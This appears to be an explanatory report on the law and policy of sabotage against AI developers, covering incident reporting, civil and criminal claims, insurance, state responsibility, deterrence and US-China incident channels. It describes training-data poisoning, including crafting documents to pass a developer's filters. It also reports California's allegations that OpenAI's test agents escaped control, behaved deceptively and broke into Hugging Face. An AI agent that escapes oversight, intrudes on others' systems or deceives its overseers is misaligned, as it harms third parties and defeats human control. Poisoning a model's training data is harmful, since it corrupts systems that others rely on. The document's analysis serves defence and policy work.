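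The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code of practice extends reporting beyond the Act to serious security breaches, including cyberattacks. A developer that has signed the code may therefore have to tell the European Commission's AI Office about sabotage that it need not report in California.

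NIS2 protects services, so it mostly concerns the companies that host a developer's training. These companies must state in their first warning whether they suspect a malicious act. Britain's 2018 rules give cloud providers 72 hours to report an incident. A bill introduced in November 2025 extends the rules to large data centres and requires a first notice within 24 hours, and operators should check which parts have taken effect.

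The American reporting rule for critical infrastructure fits sabotage best, because it covers a substantial loss of integrity or availability as well as of confidentiality (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). Congress passed the underlying act in 2022, but companies have no duty to report under it until the cybersecurity agency CISA publishes its final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including information technology companies (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026), so a large AI developer should expect to be covered. Until the rule takes effect,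 the developer can report voluntarily. CISA's new form includes questions about insider threats and is meant to help the agency connect related attacks, according to MeriTalk.

The deadlines run from different moments. If a listed company that sells cloud services in Europe discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that an intruder has disrupted its systems, and decides on Wednesday that the damage is material to investors, its European warning is due on Tuesday morning, the fuller notification on Thursday morning, and the securities filing by Tuesday 15 December. The company will have to send the first two while its engineers are still arguing about whether the cause was an attack, so it should clearly separate what it knows from what it suspects.

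### Suing or prosecuting for damage

The main American statute against sabotage is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One provision makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, which is close to how security specialists define sabotage. Victims can also sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. They have two years to do so from the act or from discovering the damage.

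In the first case, an engineer uses her own valid account to change a training setting so that the model learns less from each batch. She has probably not broken the CFAA's rules on access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. But someone who is allowed to use a system can still be convicted of damaging it. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted his employer's files, despite his argument that deleting files was part of his job. In 2025 a court in Ohio sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer at the manufacturer Eaton, to four years in prison for code that crashed its servers and locked out his colleagues when the company disabled his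 account.

It is hard to prove that she meant to do it, so the deleted log entry in the earlier example would matter a great deal in court. If the developer wins, it can claim the cost of investigating and of restoring the model. In the earlier example of tampering on day 25, restoration meant repeating $38 million of training. Sales lost because of the model's late release will be harder to recover, since the CFAA mentions lost revenue only in connection with an interruption of service.

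A stranger who posts 250 poisoned documents on public websites and never touches the developer's systems has not accessed anything without permission, but he may still have transmitted information that caused damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union had flooded a building company with phone calls and emails. A federal appeals court rejected the company's access claim, because anyone may call or email a company, but allowed its damage claim, because the messages had made its systems less usable.

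The union, however, sent its messages straight to the company, whereas the developer's own crawler fetched the poisoned documents, and other developers' crawlers probably did too. A court would have to accept that the stranger knowingly caused that transfer and intended to damage this model. Private messages in which he discussed the plan would help greatly to prove both. He might also argue that publishing text is protected speech, an argument that is more persuasive if the text is false opinion than if it is gibberish. No American court appears to have decided such a case. Pliny the Liberator's claimed poisoning of DeepSeek R1, which Banerjee and Aarne present as the work of one person acting alone, would raise the same questions.

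British law may apply to him more easily. The Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, whether or not the offender gains access. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not extend to email sent to disrupt its system. A developer could similarly argue that running a crawler does not imply consent to receive poisoned data. EU countries must criminalise deliberately damaging or altering data without right, but may exclude minor cases.

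### Why theft laws fit sabotage badly

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses its trade secret by improper means. A model's weights can be a trade secret, but an engineer who damages weights she already has access to does none of these things, so the Act does not cover this kind of sabotage. The EU's trade secrets directive is limited to the same three acts, so it does not cover it either.

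A company could sue over poisoned documents if the saboteur used its stolen secrets to write them. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, the intruders use stolen accounts to study a company's data filters, then write poisoned documents that pass them. The company could therefore sue over the documents as well as the theft. An outsider who guessed what the filters let through would not be liable.

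The Economic Espionage Act forbids altering or destroying a trade secret without authorisation, as well as copying it, if the offender knows that this will benefit a foreign government. An agent who corrupted secret weights for a foreign state might therefore be guilty even if he copied nothing. The corresponding offence for purely commercial cases requires an intention to convert the secret to someone else's economic benefit, which describes copying much better than corrupting.

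### Contracts, employees and suppliers

A contract claim doesn't depend on how the damage was done. An employee who deliberately ruins her employer's work breaches her contract and her duty of loyalty, but an individual can rarely pay for a wasted training run. ByteDance's claim against its former intern was for only about $1.1 million. The developer has no contract with a stranger who posted poisoned documents, though it does have one with a customer who poisoned the training data through his ratings of the model's answers.

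Suppliers have money to pay damages, but their contracts usually cap their liability. If a data contractor's liability is capped at one year's fees of $3 million, the developer in the $38 million example recovers about 8% of its loss. California's Supreme Court held in 2025, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw*, that such a cap does not protect a company that wilfully injures its customer. The developer can then claim its whole loss, but only if it proves that the contractor caused the harm on purpose. The cap still applies if the contractor was careless, and the CFAA expressly excludes claims over negligently designed hardware, software or firmware.

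The developer needs to agree contract terms with its suppliers before anything goes wrong. WilmerHale recommends rights to audit and test equipment, to replace or drop a supplier, and to receive notice of incidents. It also says the contract should settle who preserves evidence. A right to see the supplier's logs may be more useful than a right to damages.

| Claim | Insider with valid access | Outsider who only posted documents |
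|---|---|---|
| CFAA, unauthorised access | Weak since *Van Buren* | None |
| CFAA, damage | Strong if the developer can prove intent | Untested |
| Trade secrets | Only if she also took or misused secrets | Only if he used stolen secrets |
| Contract | Strong, but little money to recover | Usually none |

### Unknown, foreign and sovereign defendants

A company can sue people it can't yet name and use the court's powers to identify them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people who had used stolen keys to get past the safety limits of its Azure OpenAI service. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website they relied on, and two months later Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. English courts can order a company innocently involved in wrongdoing, such as a web host, to reveal who was responsible.

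Evidence abroad is harder to obtain. An American court has to ask the foreign country's authorities for help, which can take many months, and they may refuse. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Even if the developer wins a judgment, it may never collect any money from a defendant who stays in a foreign country and owns nothing outside it.

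A suit against a foreign state will probably fail. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from suits in American courts, with listed exceptions. One exception covers certain wrongful acts that cause damage in the United States, but courts generally require the entire wrongful act to have occurred there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American said that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. A federal appeals court rejected his suit because the attack was planned and the spyware sent from abroad. Another exception covers commercial activity, but in *Broidy v. Qatar* (2020) an appeals court held that a state's alleged hacking and leaking of a businessman's emails was not commercial.

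English courts have been more willing to hear such cases. In 2022 the High Court allowed a dissident in London to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. But he claimed personal injury, and the only other harm covered by the British exception to state immunity is damage to tangible property. A developer would have to persuade a judge that corrupting a model's weights counts as such damage even if the disk storing them is unharmed.

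Private companies that work for states do not get the same protection. When WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, an appeals court rejected NSO's claim to sovereign immunity, and a judge later found the company liable under the CFAA. In 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million. The judge cut this to roughly $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. A developer could therefore sue a contractor hired to sabotage its model, even though the state that hired the contractor would be immune.

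### Secrets in open court

To prove how much damage an attack did, a developer has to show how its model would have turned out without it. That means disclosing training settings, loss curves, data sources and its own security failures. Judges can seal documents and restrict them to the other side's lawyers and experts, but each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak, and a criminal defendant is entitled to test the evidence against him.

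A rival can also countersue. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over alleged theft of hardware secrets. According to Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026), OpenAI and its co-defendants filed 12 counterclaims on 27 November, some alleging that Apple got information about OpenAI's plans from a returning engineer and pressed shared suppliers to turn away OpenAI's work. Apple denies the allegations, and the court has made no finding. A developer that accuses a competitor of sabotage should expect demands for its own records on hiring, suppliers and distillation. If it mainly wants the attacks to stop, an early injunction may serve it better than a trial over damages.

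### Breaking into the attacker's systems

A developer that traces an attack to a server cannot legally break into it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exception for victims, and neither do the British and EU laws on hacking. The developer can block the attacker, plant misleading data inside its own network, plant files that reveal when someone opens them, share its findings, and ask a court for control of the attacker's domain names, as Microsoft did. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised defensive measures on a company's own systems and those of others who consent, but excluded any that give unauthorised access to a third party's system or substantially harm it. Congress has recently renewed that act only for short periods, so companies should check that its protection still applies.

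Two bills introduced in the US Congress, in 2017 and 2019, would have let victims enter an attacker's computers, after notifying the FBI, to identify the attacker or interrupt a continuing attack. Neither passed. Supporters argued that the police can pursue only a fraction of cases and that attackers who face no resistance will keep attacking. Both points are true, and speed also matters, because an intruder can wipe a server long before a foreign court replies.

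The objections to striking back are stronger for sabotage than for theft. A victim of theft might delete the stolen copy, but breaking into a saboteur's computer will not repair a model. Attackers also work from hijacked machines. If a developer strikes five servers and each has an 80% chance of belonging to the attacker, the chance of hitting at least one innocent owner is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Hugging Face's intruder worked partly from OpenAI's research systems, and a counterattack there would have damaged a company that had not ordered the intrusion. If the server belongs to a foreign intelligence service, it may mistake the break-in for an act of the developer's government. International law reserves countermeasures for states, and licensing a few companies to act under government direction would be easier to defend than a general right to strike back.

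### Feeding false answers to suspected distillers

American security agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A distiller who copies a model against the terms of service is in a poor position to complain about its quality, so the legal risk comes mainly from innocent customers mistaken for distillers. They paid for the model's ordinary answers, and a company that advertises those while secretly sending worse ones may be deceiving them under consumer protection law.

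A developer that gives false answers to suspected distillers could also give them to many honest customers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so about 92% of those receiving false answers are innocent. Clear terms that reserve the right to degrade answers would help the developer against distillers, but wrong answers could still harm honest customers.

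The risk also depends on how the developer degrades its answers. Withholding the model's reasoning or giving blander answers only makes copying less useful, but inserting faulty code or wrong medical facts could hurt people who use the copy and know nothing of the dispute. It would also let the copier argue that the developer caused damage under the CFAA by knowingly supplying text intended to spoil another company's model, which is the argument the developer would want to use against a poisoner. Blocking the account, limiting its requests or demanding proof of identity carries much less risk. Secretly giving worse answers also makes customers less likely to trust the developer. Since Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable 5, its customers have had a reason to suspect sabotage whenever Claude makes a mistake.

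### Insurance

A developer's insurance may cover losses it cannot recover from the attacker in court, but perhaps not if the attacker was a state. The leading case arose from NotPetya, malware that the American and British governments blame on Russian military intelligence. In June 2017 it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program into more than 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck had all-risks property insurance, but several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

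Merck won in a New Jersey court in 2021 and on appeal in 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, and that an attack on a drug company through accounting software did not qualify, even if a government had launched it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was behind an attack. In some model clauses, the main test is whether the government of the country where the computers are located has blamed another state. Until that government does so, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was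 responsible, but it must prove its case.

Covert damage to one company's model would rarely impair a whole country, so a policy with only the minimum exclusion should still cover it. Other clauses exclude every state-backed operation, and under one of those the developer could lose its cover by proving that a state was behind the attack. In the earlier attribution example, investigators were 54% sure that a government was responsible, which would be just enough for an insurer that only has to show that this is more likely than not. The developer should get legal advice before it publicly blames a state, though it can't conceal its evidence from the insurer.

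WilmerHale recommends checking these exclusions and their attribution standards before an incident, along with how cyber and property policies treat physical damage from a cyberattack. A developer should also ask whether "restoring data" includes retraining a model, and whether poisoned data that its own crawler collected counts as a security breach. If the policy covers only intrusions, it won't cover the loss caused by an outsider who posted poisoned documents.

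### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case concerns a developer's liability for harm that its own systems did to others without anyone ordering it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws and cites no AI statute in its heading.

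California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. California is also suing under public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

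The California Attorney General bases the case for fault on what OpenAI knew, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI knew that its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, removed safeguards while testing them, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, all while assuring the public that it kept strict control. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are allegations, but OpenAI's own account of the warning it received on 27 June supports the one about missed signs.

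California says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have concealed the others, or the higher count may use a broader definition. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are not confirmed cyberattacks.

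California is seeking court-ordered changes, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may therefore matter more than the penalties.

In response, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers have found, and that the company had cooperated with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, according to Associated Press'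 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI cannot defend itself against a charge of misleading the public by showing that other laboratories have the same problem, though this may help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A judge could take that as evidence that the practice is ordinary or that the whole industry is careless. The nuisance claim is less conventional, but in 2017 a California appeals court accepted a similar one against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. That may be why the state stresses what OpenAI knew.

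No court has yet ruled on either claim. If the theory succeeds, it could also be used against a victim of sabotage. A developer that releases a model after ignoring signs of tampering, while assuring customers that it is secure, could be liable for any harm the model causes, even though someone else corrupted it.

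## What a government can do in response

Unlike a developer, a government can impose sanctions, expel diplomats and, in some circumstances, break rules of international law that would normally bind it. How far it may go depends on whether another state is legally responsible for the attack and on which rule the attack broke.

### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in articles published in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for whatever its organs, including its army and intelligence services, do in their official capacity, even if officers exceed their orders. If Unit 74455, the Russian military unit blamed for Olympic Destroyer, corrupted a developer's model, Russia would be responsible even if nobody found an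 order to do it.

A state is responsible for a private group's actions only if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) interpreted this narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to select their targets. The court held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' crimes against civilians, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those crimes occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test for organised groups, "overall control", but the ICJ kept the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007.

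Tracing an attack to a hacking group may not settle who is legally responsible. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services. They said i-Soon sometimes broke into computers at the request of China's security ministries and sometimes did so on its own initiative, then offered the ministries what it had stolen. The hackers and tools could be the same in both cases, but China would be responsible only for the break-ins it had ordered.

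In the earlier example of a chain of evidence, investigators were 77% sure which group had carried out an attack and 54% sure that a government directed the group. If they think there is an even chance that a government directing the group also ordered this attack, the probability that the government is legally responsible is only about 27%, half of 54%.

A company's acts are not automatically acts of the state, even if the state owns the company or, as in China, the law obliges it to assist the government. A government can become responsible for an attack later by adopting it as its own, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in 1979, but praising the attackers is not enough. A government may also break international law by knowingly letting attackers use its territory. The International Court of Justice recognised a general duty not to allow this in 1949, but states disagree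 about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace.

### Which rules an attack would break

Three rules matter most. A state must respect other states' sovereignty, meaning their authority over their own territory. It must not intervene by coercing another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. The UN Charter also forbids it to use or threaten force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by nineteen experts brought together by a NATO-accredited research centre, sets out how these rules apply to cyber operations. The manual is influential but not binding. In the three invented cases below, investigators have proved that a foreign intelligence service carried out the attack in peacetime.

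Suppose a foreign intelligence service plants code that slows a private developer's cluster to 90% of its normal speed for three months. The Tallinn Manual treats causing physical damage in another state as a violation of that state's sovereignty. It also counts attacks that stop equipment from working, but its experts disagreed about how serious the loss must be, and some would not count a slowdown. France said in 2019 that breaking into French systems can itself violate French sovereignty. Britain has maintained since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations. The slowdown is not a use of force. It is also hard to show that it is a prohibited intervention unless the attacker was trying to force a change of policy, because building a commercial model is not normally a government decision.

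In another case, the service corrupts a model that an army uses to sort radar contacts, so that it misses some aircraft. The Tallinn experts considered interference with inherently governmental functions, such as defence, a violation of sovereignty even if nothing breaks. They were less united on intervention. Most thought a state can be coerced without knowing it, but a minority disagreed. That disagreement applies here because the army doesn't know that anyone is influencing its decisions.

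Whether corrupting the model is a use of force depends mainly on how closely its effects resemble those of a physical attack. If the corrupted model made the army shoot down an airliner, the resemblance would be clear because people would die. France does not rule out treating a cyber operation that compromises military systems as a use of force, even if it has no physical effects. If the two states were already at war, the model would generally be a lawful target.

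Finally, suppose the service destroys a data centre, either with a missile or by disabling the cooling and fire protection until the building burns down. Both are uses of force, because the legal test depends mainly on an act's effects. But a state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", which the ICJ limits to the gravest uses of force. The United States says any unlawful use of force can qualify. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether Stuxnet, which had physically damaged Iranian centrifuges, was an armed attack. The law is even less clear about an attack that deletes every copy of a model's weights, causing hundreds of millions of dollars in losses without damaging a building.

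The victim state may not be the developer's home state. If a rival state burns down an American company's data centre in the Emirates, the attack violates the sovereignty of the Emirates. The United States could join in the Emirates' self-defence only if the Emirates asked for help.

A cautious state is most likely to choose a quiet slowdown, which is also the hardest of the three kinds of sabotage to call illegal. That difficulty limits what the victim's government may legally do in response.

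### Responses in rising order

| Response | Legal conditions | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | None | Whatever convinces the government itself |
| Public naming | None, and no duty to publish evidence | Enough to convince allies and the public |
| Indictment | A crime under domestic law and an identifiable suspect | In the United States, probable cause to charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
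| Sanctions | Authority under domestic law | Varies, but EU courts require a solid factual basis |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by the target state | No agreed standard |
| Force in self-defence | An armed attack, or in many states' view an imminent one | Clear evidence of who attacked |

The United States used the first four of these responses after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, though not in this order. In September 2016 President Barack Obama privately told Vladimir Putin to stop and warned him of serious consequences. The US government publicly blamed Russia in October, then imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials in December. In July 2018 prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers. Russian military hackers released NotPetya and attacked the Winter Olympics during the same period, so these measures evidently did not stop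 attacks on other targets.

A private warning lets the accused government stop without admitting anything. Naming that government publicly gives up this advantage but helps other potential victims protect themselves. Indictments usually name people who will never stand trial, but those people can no longer travel safely to countries that might extradite them.

Sanctions such as travel bans and trade restrictions are usually unfriendly but lawful, so a government does not have to prove that the other state broke international law, and may not even have to allege an attack. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. A government could tighten similar controls after sabotage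 that it could not prove in court.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal. Suppose a foreign service is still slowing a developer's cluster and this violates sovereignty. The victim's government could break into the service's servers and disable them, which might otherwise violate the other state's sovereignty. The government must normally demand first that the other state stop, except in an emergency. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and reversible if possible, and must not involve force. It could not, for example, shut down a foreign banking system over $38 million of lost training.

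Countermeasures are meant to make the other state stop and repair the harm, so the victim's government must end them once the other state has done so. Covert sabotage is often over before anyone discovers it. In that case, the government could use countermeasures only to obtain compensation or other redress, since the law does not allow them as punishment.

A government that doesn't know who is responsible may be able to plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A government might use this argument to justify disabling a foreign server that was about to cause a blackout. Sabotage that only made a language model perform poorly would be very unlikely to qualify.

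Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state using it must report it to the UN Security Council immediately. If an attack on a data centre is over and the victim expects no further attacks, a retaliatory missile strike is hard to justify as self-defence and looks like an unlawful reprisal.

### Retaliating against the wrong state

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it blames the wrong government, it has no legal excuse for hacking that government or breaking a treaty obligation to it. It owes compensation, and the innocent state may take countermeasures against it. A response based on the earlier 85% finding against group A would have a 15% chance of targeting an innocent state, even if A were an arm of a foreign government.

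In October 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The following April, an American warship struck a mine and the United States attacked more platforms. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile, and called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It therefore refused to treat the American attacks as self-defence, but it denied Iran compensation on other grounds.

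A government that correctly identifies the attacking state may still harm a hospital or company in a third country if it disables a hijacked server there. The attacking state's guilt would not excuse that harm.

### When the threat of retaliation deters

A government can also threaten retaliation in advance to discourage attacks. Let G be what the attacker gains, L its loss if the victim retaliates, a the probability that the victim correctly identifies it, and r the probability that the victim then responds. The threat deters the attacker if

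a × r × L > G.

Suppose the attacker gains 100 and would lose 300 from retaliation. With a 60% chance of attribution and a 50% chance of a response once the attack is attributed, its expected loss is 0.60 × 0.50 × 300 = 90, so the attack is worthwhile. At 70% attribution, the expected loss is 105 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The threshold is just under 67%. These figures are invented, and the table shows the results for other values.

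| Situation | Attribution | Response | Loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 60% | 50% | 300 | 90 |
| Better attribution | 70% | 50% | 300 | 105 |
| Firmer response | 60% | 60% | 300 | 108 |
| Harsher threat that the victim seldom carries out | 60% | 20% | 600 | 72 |

A harsher threat can deter less than a milder one if the attacker doubts that the victim will carry it out. Good backups and frequent checks also deter attacks by reducing the attacker's gain. If they cut it from 100 to 80, the attack is no longer worthwhile even with a 60% chance of attribution. Developers can take these measures whatever their government decides.

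False accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose a state that does not attack still has a 10% chance of being blamed for somebody else's attack, and the victim again responds half the time. The state's expected loss from holding back is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 300 = 15. Even at 70% attribution, a state that attacks expects to lose 105 from retaliation and gain 100 from the attack, a net loss of only 5, so it does better to attack.

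Attackers also benefit from secrecy, since a victim must discover an attack before tracing it. If the victim discovers half of all attacks and identifies the attacker in 80% of those, the overall chance of attribution is only 40% and the attacker's expected penalty falls to 60. The attacker acts on its own estimate of these probabilities, which may be too low if the victim keeps its intelligence capabilities secret. If the victim retaliates covertly, other potential attackers may never learn of it.

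The formula leaves out the downsides of retaliation for the victim. The attacker may strike back, which is one reason a government may decide not to respond. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Under MAIM's assumptions, a state fears for its survival if a rival builds superintelligence. Such a state may also value stopping the rival at far more than 100, in which case a threat that deters ordinary sabotage would not deter it.

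Allies can increase the attacker's losses from retaliation. If joint sanctions raised the attacker's loss from 300 to 400, its expected loss in the original case would be 120. But allies may ask for evidence that the victim wants to keep secret, and they may be able to do little more than impose sanctions. In 2019 Estonia argued that states may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally, but France rejected the idea. The International Law Commission had left the question open.

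### A national strategy that does not exist yet

By December 2026 the US government had announced no specific policy for responding to sabotage of an AI developer. American policy has called for protecting AI since October 2024, when a presidential memorandum made threats to the country's AI industry a leading concern for its intelligence services. The memorandum did not state the consequences of an attack by a foreign government. *AI Security Priorities* argues that this omission encourages foreign governments to test American resolve. It rates a national deterrence strategy highest in importance among the tasks it considers, based on the opinions of fourteen workshop participants.

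Under the proposal, officials would use a detailed, largely classified document to choose a response, and the government would issue a short, deliberately less specific public statement warning rivals that attacks have consequences. Independent researchers would first work out which responses suit theft, sabotage, attacks through suppliers and coercion of staff. They would also study which legal powers the government already has, how rivals would interpret different American policies, and how deterrence would affect the wider competition over AI. Senior officials would then have to get the diplomatic, economic, military and intelligence agencies to agree, which is currently no office's responsibility.

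*AI Security Priorities* argues that the United States can usually identify who is behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this publicly. If so, a public commitment to respond could do more to deter attacks than further work on attribution, because it would raise the expected chance of a response. In the illustration, raising that chance from 50% to 60% was enough to make the attack unprofitable. But too rigid a commitment could force a government to respond when the evidence is disputed. Publicly naming AI laboratories as strategic assets could also draw attention to their value and their weaknesses.

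The proposal also raises the question of what companies and the government would owe each other. A company might have to meet security standards and report attacks in exchange for help against foreign states. It may resist if these terms threaten its foreign business or require it to reveal how badly an attack has damaged its model.

Governments elsewhere have also mostly made general commitments. In 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to follow eleven voluntary norms, one of which discourages unlawful cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, so the norm would apply more clearly to an attack on a British training cluster than to corrupting a model through public data.

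### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

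The Force first met on 15 October. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it was established for 120 days and set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, leads the work on reporting and is to review and develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems. Such a channel could be valuable to a developer that suspects sabotage if the government also shares what it knows about the intruder.

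If the 120 days run from that first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the Force is to recommend a federal role in AI, reportedly including how companies report incidents and how Washington responds. So in December these were plans rather than commitments.

The Force's known tasks also only partly cover deterrence. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, it is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". That phrase clearly covers a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank, but it may not cover a foreign intelligence service that corrupts an AI company's model without using AI. The voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September deals with the companies' own conduct, such as keeping their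 AI tools from hacking other systems.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in spring 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

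Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House gave no starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion would count, and who would answer at each end.

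Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The United States had not completed the first step at federal level, because its general reporting rule for critical infrastructure was not yet in force.

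The channel could be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing could easily have mistaken the break-in for American espionage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A phone call alone would not be enough, because the American government would also need to get OpenAI's logs quickly and be willing to show some of them to China.

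If the sabotage was deliberate, the victim could send a private warning through an established channel, but a guilty government would probably deny everything. The victim would also have to decide how much evidence to reveal, because the details could show the attacker how investigators found the sabotage. Even so, a private warning is less likely to cause a public quarrel than an accusation in the press.

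Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work towards a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The agreement he announced afterwards was instead that a human should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

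A promise to keep humans involved in major military action does not restrict sabotage, because an intelligence officer can order it personally and it may not count as military action. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
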